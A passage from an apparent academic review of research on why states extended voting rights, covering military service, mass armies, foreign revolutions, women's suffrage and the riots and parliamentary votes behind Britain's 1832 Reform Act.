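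Japan abolished the tax requirement for voting in 1925, twenty years after its last major land war. Riots over the price of rice had spread across the country in 1918, and large demonstrations for suffrage followed. A coalition of parties that had promised reform won the election of 1924, and its reform raised the electorate from about 3 million to 12 million. The same parliament made it a crime to join a group opposed to the imperial system or to private property. Together, the two laws suggest that the government wanted to satisfy moderate workers and suppress radical ones. Men on active service still could not vote, which suggests that the reform was not meant to reward soldiers.

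Colonial soldiers usually got less. Well over a million Indians served Britain in the First World War. In 1917 the British government promised gradual self-government, and an act of 1919 gave about 5 million of some 240 million people a vote for provincial councils with limited powers. In provinces such as Punjab, discharged soldiers qualified to vote whatever their wealth. But in 1919 Britain also extended its wartime powers of detention, and troops killed hundreds of people at a protest meeting in Amritsar.

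In French West Africa, military service secured the citizenship of a group that could already vote. The African residents of four coastal towns in Senegal had elected a deputy to the French parliament, on and off, since 1848, although officials disputed whether they were citizens. In 1914 they elected Blaise Diagne, the first Black African to hold the seat. He got parliament to pass laws in 1915 and 1916 that made these residents liable for service in the regular French army and confirmed them as citizens. In 1918 he helped recruit more than 60,000 men from the rest of West Africa, nearly all of whom went home as colonial subjects with no vote. Algeria falls between these two cases. About 170,000 Muslim Algerians served, and a 1919 law gave some 400,000 men a vote in local elections but not in elections to the French parliament.

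Levy's idea of convertibility fits these differences better than the participation ratio. The men of the Senegalese towns had a deputy who could demand something in return for their service, while recruits from the interior had no representative, and French officials could conscript them by force.

### Reform in neutral countries

Several countries that stayed out of the First World War extended the vote while it lasted. In 1917 the Netherlands gave the vote to all men. The religious parties accepted this in return for equal state funding for their schools, a deal the parties had been discussing since before the war. Denmark's new constitution of 1915 gave the vote to women and servants, after a long dispute over the privileges of the upper house. Iceland, which then shared a king with Denmark and had no army, gave the vote to women and male servants over 40 in the same year.

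The war also affected neutral countries. The Dutch government kept about 200,000 men under arms in case of invasion, and they could have asked for something in return, but the terms of the Dutch reform suggest that it came from party bargaining. Fear of unrest could explain Sweden's second reform. Swedish Conservatives had blocked equal suffrage for years, then gave way in December 1918, weeks after revolution broke out in Germany and while Swedish socialists were holding mass demonstrations. Comparing only countries that fought would mean crediting the war with reforms that might have happened anyway.

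### Why mass armies grew and shrank

Mass armies existed for a fairly short time. Onorato and colleagues compiled data on the size of the armed forces in thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and analysed the 443 cases in which one of these countries was at war in a given year.

| Century | Average size of forces in war years | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
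| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They attribute the growth in army size to railways. An army on foot had to live off the land it crossed or bring food by wagon, and one with millions of men would soon have starved. Napoleon's troops moved fast partly because they had used up the food nearby. Trains could carry far more food, ammunition and men, and the telegraph let generals command these larger armies. To fill armies of this size, states had to recruit the middle classes as well as the poor.

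Onorato and colleagues test whether the size of military forces changed after three dates, allowing for permanent differences between countries. After 1859, when France first used railways on a large scale in war, forces were larger by about 2 million men and by 2.1 percent of the population. After 1970, around when modern cruise missiles became practical, they were smaller by about 1.2 million men and 2 percent of the population. They find no significant change after 1789. The published version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), also finds little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point.

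The more direct test uses the length of each country's railways. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track is associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime, and the break in 1859 largely disappears once the analysis includes track length. This result would be undermined if states built railways because they planned large armies, but research on the period from 1860 to 1912 suggests that governments under military threat took over existing railways and didn't build more.

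The evidence on missiles is weaker because great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and countries that acquired cruise missiles were also acquiring nuclear weapons and other long-range weapons. The explanation is still plausible, because a commander who can hit a distant target precisely needs fewer soldiers near it. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners worried that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army across Europe.

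The timing of these reforms limits what military service can explain. Britain's reform of 1832 and France's of 1848 came before railways made mass armies possible. The average share of people under arms was no higher in the nineteenth century than in the seventeenth, yet electorates grew enormously. This is a problem for Andreski's theory, which depends on the share of people under arms rather than the number. However, the figures count only men serving at one time, in years of war, and leave out reserves. A country that trained each year's young men and sent them home could have far more men with military experience than the size of its army suggests.

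Voting rights may also affect the size of armies. Onorato and colleagues find that, after controlling for other factors, democracies at war mobilise about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other states. This may be because people who can vote are more willing to fight, or because voters choose governments that fight only wars with broad support.

### Whether firearms made democracy

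According to a popular argument, knights ruled because armour and warhorses were expensive, and cheap guns then let ordinary people resist them. George Orwell made a similar argument in 1945, writing that ages dominated by expensive weapons tend towards despotism, while cheap, simple weapons give ordinary people a chance. He counted the musket and the rifle among the democratic weapons.

The chronology fits poorly with the idea that firearms broadened political power. Handguns were common on European battlefields by the mid-sixteenth century, and monarchies in most of Europe grew stronger over the next 250 years. The Ottoman and Mughal empires expanded with gunpowder weapons, and Japanese warlords used thousands of guns in the 1570s while unifying the country under a military government. A musket was cheap, but an effective army also needed drill, artillery, fortresses and regular pay, which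 kings could afford and peasants couldn't. Some Swiss communities governed themselves through assemblies of armed men when their main weapons were still pikes and halberds.

The argument seems stronger for the United States, where gun ownership and voting were both common among white men by the early nineteenth century. But land was also cheap and labour scarce, and the country used armed patrols to keep millions of people enslaved.

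Later guns probably made popular uprisings harder. Friedrich Engels, who had fought in the German revolution of 1849, wrote in 1895 that street barricades had become largely obsolete. Soldiers now had magazine rifles and better artillery, and railways could double the size of a city's garrison in a day. He advised socialists to make the most of the ballot for the time being.

A narrower version of the claim survives these objections. Armed conscripts can threaten a government if they stop obeying it. In March 1917 soldiers of the Petrograd garrison refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. German sailors mutinied at the end of October 1918, and less than two weeks later a revolutionary government announced equal suffrage for men and women. Both the old governments had lost control of their forces and were not rewarding them for service, so these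 cases belong as much to the threat of revolution as to military service.

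## Statistics across countries, for men and for women

Cross-country statistics include the years without reform, which studies of single reforms leave out. If riots preceded ten reforms, the strength of the evidence that riots lead to reform still depends on whether a hundred other riots were followed by none. The usual unit of analysis is the country-year, such as Sweden in 1907.

The table summarizes the design of the main studies. *War and the political zeitgeist* (Hicks, 2013) and *Men, women, and the ballot* (Braun and Kvasnicka, 2013) cover only women.

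| Study | Places and years | What counts as reform | Supposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen) | 12 Western European countries, or up to 21 European ones, 1820–1938 | A larger share of men with the vote, or the year of a reform | Revolutions in other European countries |
| *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski) | Worldwide; data on unrest mostly after 1918 | Votes for poorer classes, for women, or for both | Strikes, riots and demonstrations |
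| Ingesson and colleagues | Worldwide, 1817–2000 | Votes for more classes of men | Conscription, in war and in peace |
| Ansell and Samuels | Worldwide, nineteenth and twentieth centuries | A change to democracy | Inequality of income and of land |
| Hicks | Many countries, twentieth century | Votes for women | War with another country |
| Braun and Kvasnicka | US states and territories, 1869–1919 | Votes for women | A shortage of women |

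### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Unrest at home is a poor measure of the threat of revolution. Reform campaigns can also produce unrest, and an elite that concedes early may prevent riots, so the most effective threats may be followed by the least unrest. In a 2007 article on twelve Western European countries after 1880, Kim found that strikes and reforms were correlated. According to Aidt and Jensen, that result does not hold up once the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries or for shocks that hit all of them at once.

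They count revolutions abroad instead. The Danish king, for example, heard about the Paris revolution of February 1848 and could draw conclusions from it, though Danish politics had not caused it. In their version of the revolution model, neither the elite nor the excluded know how vulnerable the regime is. Both see a successful revolution in a neighboring country as a sign that a revolt at home could succeed too. The elite then extends the vote or turns to repression, whichever leaves it better off.

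Aidt and Jensen define a revolutionary event as a month or more in which at least two armed groups with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state. They find 42 in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and use the 16 largest for their main results. One version of the measure counts every event equally, while others give more weight to events in nearby capitals or in countries with related languages.

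In the Western European sample, one extra major revolution goes with an immediate rise of almost 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. The model lets each year's change carry over into later years, so the long-run rise is around 30 points, but this figure is sensitive to how long the changes persist. In a separate analysis of timing, an extra revolution raises the odds of a reform in the same year by 75 percent. If a country had a 3 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year, its chance would rise to about 5 percent. The effect is smaller in the sample of 21 countries, which has less data on other possible causes.

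Nearer revolutions have a larger effect, as the theory predicts. Aidt and Jensen estimate that a revolution 500 kilometres away adds about 2.4 percentage points to the share of men with the vote, and one 1,500 kilometres away adds about 0.5.

### Fear or ideas

Liberals in Copenhagen also read the news from Paris, and that news could have persuaded people without frightening anyone. The spread of ideas would produce the same pattern, including the stronger effect at short distances, because ideas also spread more easily between neighbouring countries.

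Aidt and Jensen try to separate the two in several ways. One is to compare countries only with each other in the same year, which removes any change in ideas that all of Europe shared. This also removes most of the evidence, because nearly every country faced the same foreign revolutions. Permanent differences between countries and shared yearly changes together account for 98 percent of the variation in the simple count of revolutions, and 87 percent in the count weighted by distance. The effect estimated from the remaining variation is only slightly smaller, but much less certain.

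Another approach counts influential liberal or radical writers, using a list of 371 chosen by country experts that includes John Stuart Mill and Victor Hugo. The number living in a country, or in exile from it, has no clear effect on suffrage, and controlling for it does not weaken the effect of revolutions. But the number of liberal writers alive in 1848 is a poor measure of how quickly their ideas spread that March.

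Inequality offers a better test. If elites acted out of fear, those with more to lose from redistribution should have been readier to choose repression. Aidt and Jensen find a weaker response to foreign revolutions in more unequal countries, which the spread of ideas doesn't obviously explain. But they have inequality data for only some of the countries, and the Gini coefficient ranges only from 0.47 to 0.56. They also put the effect at about 1.38 for a country with an average Gini of 0.52, but the equation they print gives about 0.4 at that level and zero at 0.53.

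The speed of some concessions suggests that rulers acted out of fear. Revolution reached Paris on 22 February 1848 and Vienna on 12 March. The Danish king gave way on 18 March, and the Dutch and Belgian governments announced reforms before the end of the month. Rulers are unlikely to have changed their principles in a few weeks. The crowds threatening them may well have been acting on new ideas, though, in which case those ideas led to reform indirectly.

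Aidt and Jensen also suggest that foreign revolutions may have strengthened reformers within the elite. A minister who already wanted reform could point to revolution in Paris and tell his colleagues that refusing reform was dangerous. The threat of revolution would still matter, but partly because it gave reformers an argument in a dispute that had other causes.

Some of Aidt and Jensen's cases are questionable. They count Denmark's 1915 reform as coinciding with a revolution in Portugal, but their own chronology dates the Danish announcement to 7 May, three days before the Portuguese rising. They also list France in 1820 as an extension of the suffrage, although that year's electoral law gave the richest quarter of voters a second vote. Such cases do not account for the main result, which is similar when they compare each year's suffrage with the previous year's revolutions.

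They also estimate that, to explain the whole effect, an unmeasured cause would have to be between 2.5 and 5.9 times as closely related to foreign revolutions as the causes they measured. They consider this highly implausible. The estimate is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the causes they measured explain little.

The main exception is war, which goes with a rise of 3 to 4 percentage points in the share of men who could vote but has no clear effect on when reforms happened. Modernisation, meaning higher incomes, more schooling and urbanisation, has little support as an explanation in the 2011 working paper. In the published version, income helps predict the timing of reforms, but schooling and urbanisation mostly do not.

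### Different causes for class and for sex

In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski separates reforms that gave the vote to poorer people from reforms that gave it to women. He finds that the reforms for poorer people were more likely when there were more strikes, riots and demonstrations, while those for women depended on party competition. A study that combines the two kinds of reform would average over different causes and might underestimate the effect of each.

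His evidence on class has weaknesses that Aidt and Jensen's does not. He measures unrest at home, using data that start after the First World War, when most of Western Europe had already given the vote to nearly all men. He also leaves out the United States, because its states set their own rules. But he covers Latin America and other regions that studies of Europe do not, and he reaches a similar conclusion about revolution in a different way.

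Przeworski finds no support for the military explanation in reforms that extended the vote by class. He tests both the size of the army and whether a country was at war, and finds that these reforms were no more or less likely in wartime than in ordinary peacetime. Governments often treated soldiers as a danger to elections. His records include 1,003 country-years in which the law barred military personnel from voting, compared with 623 in which it barred slaves. Reductions in the voting age, by contrast, were much more likely just after wars. But 98 of the 158 came when suffrage was already universal, so they mostly gave the vote to younger people rather than poorer ones.

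### Conscripts in wartime

Ingesson and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about military service by looking at conscription and war together. They study 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and count 47 extensions of suffrage, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985.

| Situation | Estimated chance that more men gain the vote in a given year |
|---|---|
| No conscription, in war or peace | About 1.5% |
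| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% |

Only the wartime figure for conscripts differs reliably from the others. At that rate of 11.9 percent a year, a country would have about a 40 percent chance of reform over a four-year war. This difference helps explain why Japan and Russia could conscript men for decades without giving them the vote, although both also fought large wars with conscripts without such a reform. It may also explain why Przeworski, who did not test the combination of conscription and war, found no effect.

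A government could give conscripts the vote to compensate them for their service or because it fears them. Ingesson and colleagues argue that if fear were the reason, reforms should come after a war, when armed men return home, and should include wider changes, such as making the government answer to parliament. They find no relationship between conscription and a change to democracy, even just after a war, and conclude that governments were compensating soldiers.

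That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They do not control for riots or for revolutions abroad, so a government that feared revolution in 1918 would look the same in their data as one that was rewarding its army. Their test of democratization also mostly covers events other than extensions of the vote, since only three of the changes to democracy in their sample happened in the same year as an extension. They also describe Germany's male suffrage, one of their two main examples, as following the war with France in 1870–71, but the North German Confederation had introduced it in 1867.

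### Inequality of land and of income

Ansell and Samuels test income inequality and land inequality separately. As their theory predicts, countries with more unequal incomes were more likely to become democratic, and countries with more unequal landownership were less likely to.

This result is some of the best evidence against the idea that fear of taxation is the main obstacle to democracy. If that idea were right, income inequality should make elites resist democracy. The result also fits Ziblatt's findings on the failed Prussian reform of 1912.

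The outcome measured is whether a country was a democracy, so the result is only indirectly about who could vote. The income data are also thin. For the nineteenth century, much of the evidence comes from estimates by François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson, who divided the world into 33 countries and groups of countries, so many countries share a figure with their neighbours. Landownership estimates usually rely on the share of farmland in family farms, which leaves out how much political control large landowners had over the people who worked for them.

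Aidt and Jensen used the same source of data on income inequality and found that inequality weakened the response to foreign revolutions. The two findings are compatible if unequal countries had both stronger new groups and more frightened elites, but the data are too coarse to show whether they did.

### Women as the hardest test

If economic usefulness earned people the vote, British women should have been able to vote for Parliament much earlier than they did. They made up about 30 percent of Britain's recorded workforce in both 1851 and 1911, and the census missed much of their work on farms and in family businesses. Nearly all the men in that workforce also depended on women's unpaid work at home.

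One could reply that women's work became politically important only when it moved into offices and professions. Przeworski's figures for four countries put the share of adult women in non-manual jobs around 1900 at 1.5 percent in Sweden, 2.4 percent in Denmark and 2.8 percent in France, and at 1.6 percent in Germany in 1907. The share passed 5 percent in these countries only after the First World War. Comparing the four countries counts against this reply, although the timing seems to support it. France had the highest share but gave women the vote last, by more than twenty years.

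Women's work was useful but gave them little bargaining power. They could not easily withhold their labour as a group, because they worked in separate households, often for their own families. Employers and husbands could rely on their work without offering them political rights.

Acemoglu and Robinson leave women out of their model. They argue that women's votes do little to redistribute income from rich to poor, so social values should matter more than money in the decision to give women the vote. That is a reasonable limit on the model, but their premise about redistribution is doubtful. Przeworski cites research by John Lott and Lawrence Kenny on the United States, and by Burton Abrams and Russell Settle on Switzerland, which found that welfare spending rose after women gained the vote. He adds that this doesn't show the men who voted for reform wanted more spending.

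Women also gained the vote in several ways. Teele finds that 44 percent of countries extended it through gradual reforms, while 28 percent had women's suffrage imposed by a conqueror or colonial power. In 15 percent, women gained the vote in a reform that covered all citizens. The remaining 14 percent were mixed cases, often countries returning to democracy.

The threat of revolution can explain some of the reforms that extended the vote to everyone at once. Finland, then ruled by Russia, gave all adults the vote in 1906, after a general strike there and a revolution in Russia. The threat is a much weaker explanation for gradual reforms, in which women sought the vote when most men already had it.

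### Whether war work earned women the vote

Hicks finds that, during the twentieth century, countries that had fought a war with another country were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. He uses survival analysis, which follows each country until it reforms and compares it with countries that have not yet reformed. The result holds when he controls for other common explanations of women's suffrage.

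War may have this effect for reasons unrelated to women's work. Defeated empires broke up, and the new states had to write constitutions. Inkstick's *Imagine the War Home Part II* quotes a count of at least 24 European countries where women won the vote in the six years after the First World War, and links this to the fall of the Ottoman, Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires. Occupiers also changed electoral laws, as in Japan in 1945. In such cases the war removed the people who had blocked reform, so women might have gained the vote even if few had worked in factories.

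Ingesson and colleagues find no relationship between conscription and reforms that gave the vote only to women. They treat this as a check on their result for men, since these countries did not conscript women on any large scale. It is a weak test of whether women's war work helped them win the vote, because it leaves out reforms that gave the vote to women and men together. Britain's 1918 Act was one of those reforms, and Ingesson and colleagues attribute its provisions for women mainly to women's support for the war effort.

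The details of the British Act count against that explanation. Women had to be at least 30, and most also had to occupy property or be married to a man who did. Many of the women who had filled shells or taken over men's jobs were in their twenties, so they still could not vote. A housewife of 45 who had done no war work could vote if her husband was a householder. Politicians set the higher age largely because women would otherwise have outnumbered men on the register.

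War work probably helped opponents to change sides. Herbert Asquith, who had resisted women's suffrage as prime minister, told the Commons in March 1917 that women's part in the war had changed the case for it. But women's suffrage already had considerable support before the war. In 1911 the Commons backed a limited women's suffrage bill by 255 votes to 88 at its second reading, but the government declined to give it enough time to become law.

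Women in France contributed at least as much to the war but were rewarded much less. Siegel (2023), in *The peaceful case for giving women the vote*, describes how Marguerite de Witt Schlumberger, who led the French Union for Women's Suffrage, told members in 1914 to put aside their claim to political rights and serve the country. By the end of the war, more than 400,000 women worked in the munitions industry, and many others ran farms. In 1919 the lower house voted by more than three to one to give women the vote. The Senate rejected the proposal in 1922 by 156 votes to 134, and Frenchwomen did not get the vote until 1944.

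The war-work explanation can still fit France if service was not always enough to win women the vote, but then something else has to explain why it was enough in one country and not in the other. In France, the Radicals, who were strong in the Senate, feared that Catholic women would vote for the right.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these differences. The most direct evidence that war work mattered comes from *The Political Economy of Women's Suffrage and World War I* (Arnsbarger, 2023), which uses records of where American women worked in war-related industries. It finds that a 3.65 percentage point increase in women's participation in the workforce between 1910 and 1920 was associated with about 14 points more political support for the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote nationally.

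The effect of war work is still hard to separate from regional differences. The 1910 census counted unusually many women in the South as farm workers, so the recorded share of women working there tended to fall by 1920. Many southern politicians also opposed the amendment because they did not want federal interference with their exclusion of Black voters. Low growth in women's work and low support for the amendment could therefore be correlated even if one did not cause the other.

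### Parties, movements and places with few women

Teele's explanation, based on party competition and the support politicians expect from women, fits the French case better. Her book *Forging the Franchise* (2018), which compares Britain, France and the United States, argues that organised movements also play a part, since they can campaign for their allies and give them some idea of how women might vote.

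In Britain, the largest suffragist organisation agreed in 1912 to support Labour candidates, which meant the governing Liberals could lose seats. French Radicals faced no comparable pressure, and they expected women's votes to hurt them. On this account, the war mattered mostly because it changed governments and party alliances.

A study that records only votes in parliament can easily overlook the women's movement. In *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, DuBois objects to saying that governments "granted" women the vote, because in the overwhelming majority of cases a women's movement had demanded it first. But a movement was not sufficient. France had one for decades before women won the vote, and American women campaigned from the 1840s for a national vote that they won in 1920.

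Teele's argument is hard to test because nobody can observe what politicians expected. A historian can usually find a reason why a party that supported women's suffrage might have hoped to gain from it, or why a party that opposed it might have feared to lose. The argument is strongest where politicians stated their expectations before the vote, as Belgian and French anticlericals did, and where they acted against their declared principles, as the Belgian Socialists did when they dropped women's suffrage.

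Braun and Kvasnicka test another possible reason why men were willing to share power, which is a shortage of women. Western American states had far more men than women, and they gave women the vote much earlier than eastern states did. In a 2010 working paper, Braun and Kvasnicka identify the shortage as the single most important reason for the West's lead. The result also holds when they compare each state with itself over time.

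Male voters risked less by giving women the vote where women were scarce. Women make up only a seventh of the enlarged electorate in a territory with six men for every woman, but half if the numbers are equal, and then they could change the result of any election in which they voted differently from men. Braun and Kvasnicka add that a state might have offered the vote to attract more women, as some of Wyoming's legislators hoped to do.

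If states used the vote to attract women, scarcity gave women something like the bargaining power of colonial settlers. If men instead let women vote because there were too few of them to matter, women gained the vote because they were weak. That is the opposite of the revolution model, in which large numbers make excluded people harder to refuse. The second explanation, the political-cost mechanism, seems stronger, because few women can have moved to Wyoming just to vote.

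Utah is an exception because it had roughly equal numbers of men and women when it gave women the vote in 1870, two months after Wyoming. Its Mormon leaders expected women to support them against a federal government that wanted to end polygamy. Western states also had newer constitutions and weaker party organisations, either of which could have made reform easier.

Braun and Kvasnicka also argue that women's suffrage is a problem for theories that explain the extension of the vote by force, because women neither won the vote by force nor threatened to use it. This is broadly right for the American states. British suffragettes did set fire to buildings and plant bombs before 1914, but they never came close to endangering the state, and the government did not concede the vote while the attacks continued.

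### Few countries and crowded years

These studies contain less independent evidence than one would expect from their sample sizes. Aidt and Jensen's main analysis has 1,069 country-years but only about 35 reforms, and 12 of those fall in 1848–49 or 1917–19. Dropping the years after 1913 leaves their estimate almost unchanged, so the result does not depend on the First World War. Without those years, though, the estimate depends heavily on the events of 1830 and 1848. Europe had a handful of revolutionary waves in this period, and each reached many countries at once.

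Countries also copied each other. If the Netherlands reformed because Belgium had, the two reforms are not separate tests of a theory. Aidt and Jensen adjust their margins of error for this. They also find that reforms abroad predict the timing of reforms at home, but not the share of men with the vote. The timing result is ambiguous, because an elite might copy a neighbour's reform out of admiration or because it took the reform as a sign that the neighbour had seen a revolution coming.

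The hardest problem is that possible causes occurred together, above all at the end of the First World War. A researcher can remove whatever all countries shared in a given year by comparing them only with each other in that year. But if the Russian Revolution frightened every elite in Europe, this also removes most of the effect of that fear. Without the adjustment, an estimate of the effect of revolution may include some of the effects of the war. More data from quieter periods does not help much, because separating the causes requires years in which one was present without the others.

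## Tests within single countries: riots, votes in Parliament and bond prices

Comparing districts within one country avoids some of these problems, because people in every district had the same government and heard the same news from abroad. Researchers have studied Britain's Reform Act of 1832 more closely in this way than any other reform.

### How the 1832 Act passed

The rules for electing the House of Commons had barely changed in nearly two centuries. Most of England's 244 constituencies elected two members. Many were small market towns or villages, while the growing industrial cities outside London, except Liverpool, had no members of their own. Dunwich, a medieval port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had 232 inhabitants and about 33 voters in 1831 but still elected two members. In "rotten boroughs" like this one, a local landowner usually chose the members.

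The Tories, whose leaders opposed any reform, lost power in November 1830. The new prime minister, Earl Grey, led the Whigs, an aristocratic party that had long wanted to give votes to "respectable" property owners and seats to the industrial cities. In March 1831 his government's bill passed its first important vote in the Commons by 302 to 301. After the government lost a vote on a detail, Grey asked the king for a new election, which became in effect a referendum on reform. The reformers won easily, and in July the Commons passed a new bill by 367 to 231.

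The House of Lords rejected that bill by 41 votes on 7 October, according to Osborne, and riots followed. In April 1832 the Lords narrowly approved a third version in principle, but in May they passed a hostile amendment. Grey asked the king to appoint enough new lords to outvote the opposition. The king refused, Grey resigned, and protests spread through the Midlands and the North in what became known as the Days of May. The Duke of Wellington, a Tory, tried to form a government and failed. The king then gave way, and the Lords passed the bill by 106 to 22 without any new appointments.

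Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, put the electorate at 2 to 3 percent of the English population before the Act and 4 to 6 percent after it. But Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, point out that the Act also took the vote from many poorer men, so the electorate shrank in a third of constituencies.

### Riots and the election of 1831

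In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers and clergymen. The disturbances became known as the Swing riots, after the mythical Captain Swing whose name was signed on threatening letters. They began on 3 August 1830 near Sevenoaks in Kent, peaked in November and ended the following spring. Nearly all of them fell between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831.

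Aidt and Franck use this timing to test whether nearby violence made voters more willing to accept reform. They map 2,818 riots and count how many took place within 10 km of each of the 244 constituencies. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and 35 had none. They compare this count with the share of seats won by Whigs and the few Radicals who voted with them. That share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831.

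Riots may have been more common in places that were already turning to the Whigs, or in places that favoured the Tories. Aidt and Franck deal with this partly by controlling for earlier election results, local occupations, population and the influence of patrons. They also use travel time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, as an instrumental variable. The riots spread along the main roads as labourers saw or heard about rioting nearby, so travel time from Sevenoaks affected how many riots a place had.

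For each extra day's walk from Sevenoaks, a constituency had about 1.03 fewer riots nearby, and the reformers' share of its seats was 2.6 percentage points lower. If distance affected the election only through the riots, each riot added about 2.5 points to the reformers' share (2.6 divided by 1.03). The table compares this estimate with two others.

| Method | Estimated effect on the reformers' share | Implied average rise across constituencies |
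|---|---|---|
| Least squares, with controls | 0.47 points per riot | 4.5 points |
| Matching constituencies that had more than one riot with similar ones that had one or none | About 14 points where there was more than one riot | About 11 points |
| Instrumental variable | 2.5 points per riot | 24 points |
| Actual rise, 1830 to 1831 | | 13.7 points |

The least-squares estimate accounts for a third of the actual rise, based on an average of 9.5 riots at 0.47 points each. Aidt and Franck say it accounts for about half. They seem to have used 5.2 points, the difference between heavily and lightly affected constituencies, but even that is less than two-fifths of the rise. They say the other estimates are two to five times as large as the least-squares one.

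The instrumental estimate has the opposite problem. If the riots added 24 points, the reformers would have lost about 10 points without them, which is hard to believe in an election fought over a popular reform. The margin of error is wide, though, and on the more cautious calculation it barely includes the least-squares figure. The riots probably helped the reformers, but it isn't clear by how much.

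The riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, when most voting took place before they had spread, or those of the 1826 and 1835 elections. If the riots had only occurred in places that had always leaned towards the Whigs, they should predict those results too. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect in 1831, which suggests that voters reacted to what happened near them.

These checks cannot rule out that something else in the south-east that winter helped the Whigs there. Distance from Sevenoaks is also closely related to latitude and longitude, and when Aidt and Franck control for these, distance no longer predicts the number of riots well. A test designed for weak predictors still detects an effect, but its size is even less certain.

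### The rioters did not get the vote

The labourers who rioted still had no vote after the 1832 Reform Act, and two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher. Reform would be an odd response to their violence, because it gave them nothing.

Aidt and Franck argue that voters feared the labourers because middle-class dissidents and radical speakers, who were more dangerous, might use rural violence to start a revolution. In their account, a limited reform would satisfy enough of these dissidents and speakers to prevent one. Jack and Lagunoff's model allows for something similar, since its nobles respond to restless peasants by sharing power with poorer nobles.

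Some working-class radicals saw the bill in much the same way and opposed it. Osborne reproduces a November 1831 article from the *Poor Man's Guardian* that compares the government to a rich man who owes a sovereign to each of twenty men. He pays the five strongest and most influential in full, rather than giving all twenty a first instalment of five shillings, and asks the five to keep the other fifteen away.

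The evidence from the riots suggests that fear of disorder led some voters to accept reform, which supports only part of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. In their model, elites extend the vote because the people who threaten them would not believe a promise of money. The election results don't test that claim, because the rioters got neither votes nor lasting payments. Middle-class reformers may have wanted a guarantee of future influence, but the riots don't measure how much of a threat those reformers posed.

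The 1831 election was only one of several points where the bill could have failed. Aidt and Franck acknowledge that their results don't explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform. They think that without the riots, Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually, but not in 1832.

### How members of Parliament voted

Members of Parliament had reasons unrelated to riots for supporting or opposing reform. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019) examines the Commons vote that the reformers won by 302 to 301. It compares the effects of violence, peaceful campaigning and political self-interest on English members' votes.

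Party mattered most in Aidt and Franck's analysis of the 466 English members who voted. Whigs and Radicals were about 84 percentage points more likely to support the bill than otherwise similar Tories. After adjusting for party, Aidt and Franck find that members were more likely to vote for the bill if their constituencies had sent more petitions for reform or held more public meetings. Urban violence had some effect, but rural violence had none. When considered together, petitions and campaigning mattered more than violence.

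The evidence on urban violence also depends on London, which had a lot of both violence and peaceful protest. When Aidt and Franck leave London out, the effect of urban violence is only weakly significant. When they also account for rural violence, petitions and campaigning, that effect disappears, but the effect of petitions remains.

Self-interest made some difference. Members from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to support the bill. Members whose constituencies the bill would abolish were not clearly less likely to support it, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

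Aidt and Franck calculate that the bill would have failed if any one of urban violence, campaigning or self-interest had been absent. But two more votes against the bill would have been enough to defeat it, so a cause could be decisive even if it influenced very few people.

It is puzzling that rural riots had no effect on this vote but a large effect on the election a few weeks later. One possible reason is that most members had homes in London and did not live in their constituencies, so they had less direct experience of the riots than local voters did. Another is that the two studies measure riots differently. The election study counts riots within 10 km of a constituency, whereas the study of the Commons vote uses county-wide figures, which may hide local effects.

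In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, an earlier study of voting on the bill, Aidt and Franck suggest that the threat of revolution may have won over reluctant Whigs, but they found no sign that it weakened Tory opposition. If the parties did react differently, the threat could bring about change only once a party that already leaned towards reform was in power.

### What Earl Grey meant by revolution

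Acemoglu and Robinson rely partly on a remark by Grey. They quote him as telling Parliament, when he introduced the reform in 1831, that nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did, and that he aimed to prevent "the necessity of revolution".

Osborne found that the quotation combines two separate statements. Grey's remark about revolution comes from his first speech as prime minister, on 22 November 1830, more than three months before the government had a bill to introduce. According to the official record, he said, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." The remark about universal suffrage comes from the *Poor Man's Guardian* a year later, which gave no place or date for it. Lord John Russell, not Grey, introduced every version of the bill.

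These errors don't change much, because Grey did tell Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage. Osborne's more important objection is that by "revolution" Grey meant a complete change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and not an uprising. On this reading, Grey expected a modest reform to satisfy the public and make a radical one unnecessary.

The surrounding text gives this reading some support. Just before the famous line, Grey said that people who would reject a moderate reform "expect revolution and not reform", which makes revolution sound like an extreme version of reform. But he had also just warned against "sudden change and violent disturbance", and he spoke in the month when the Swing riots peaked, so his audience could easily have thought of both meanings.

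Even on Osborne's reading, Grey was making a small concession to avoid a larger one. The pressure to concede could have come from petitions and public opinion as easily as from fear of violence, so his remark is weak evidence for the threat of revolution in particular. He also made it in a speech meant to win support from lords who disliked reform, so it may not reveal his own reasons.

### Control of the Crown, taxes and the police

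Cox and colleagues argue that the Whigs were more worried about the king and his allies than about the poor. Since 1689 Parliament had controlled military spending year by year, but it granted each monarch a fund for life, the Civil List, to pay for civil government. Ministers used jobs, pensions and contracts paid from this fund to buy the loyalty of members of Parliament. Great landowners allied with the Crown controlled many other members through rotten boroughs.

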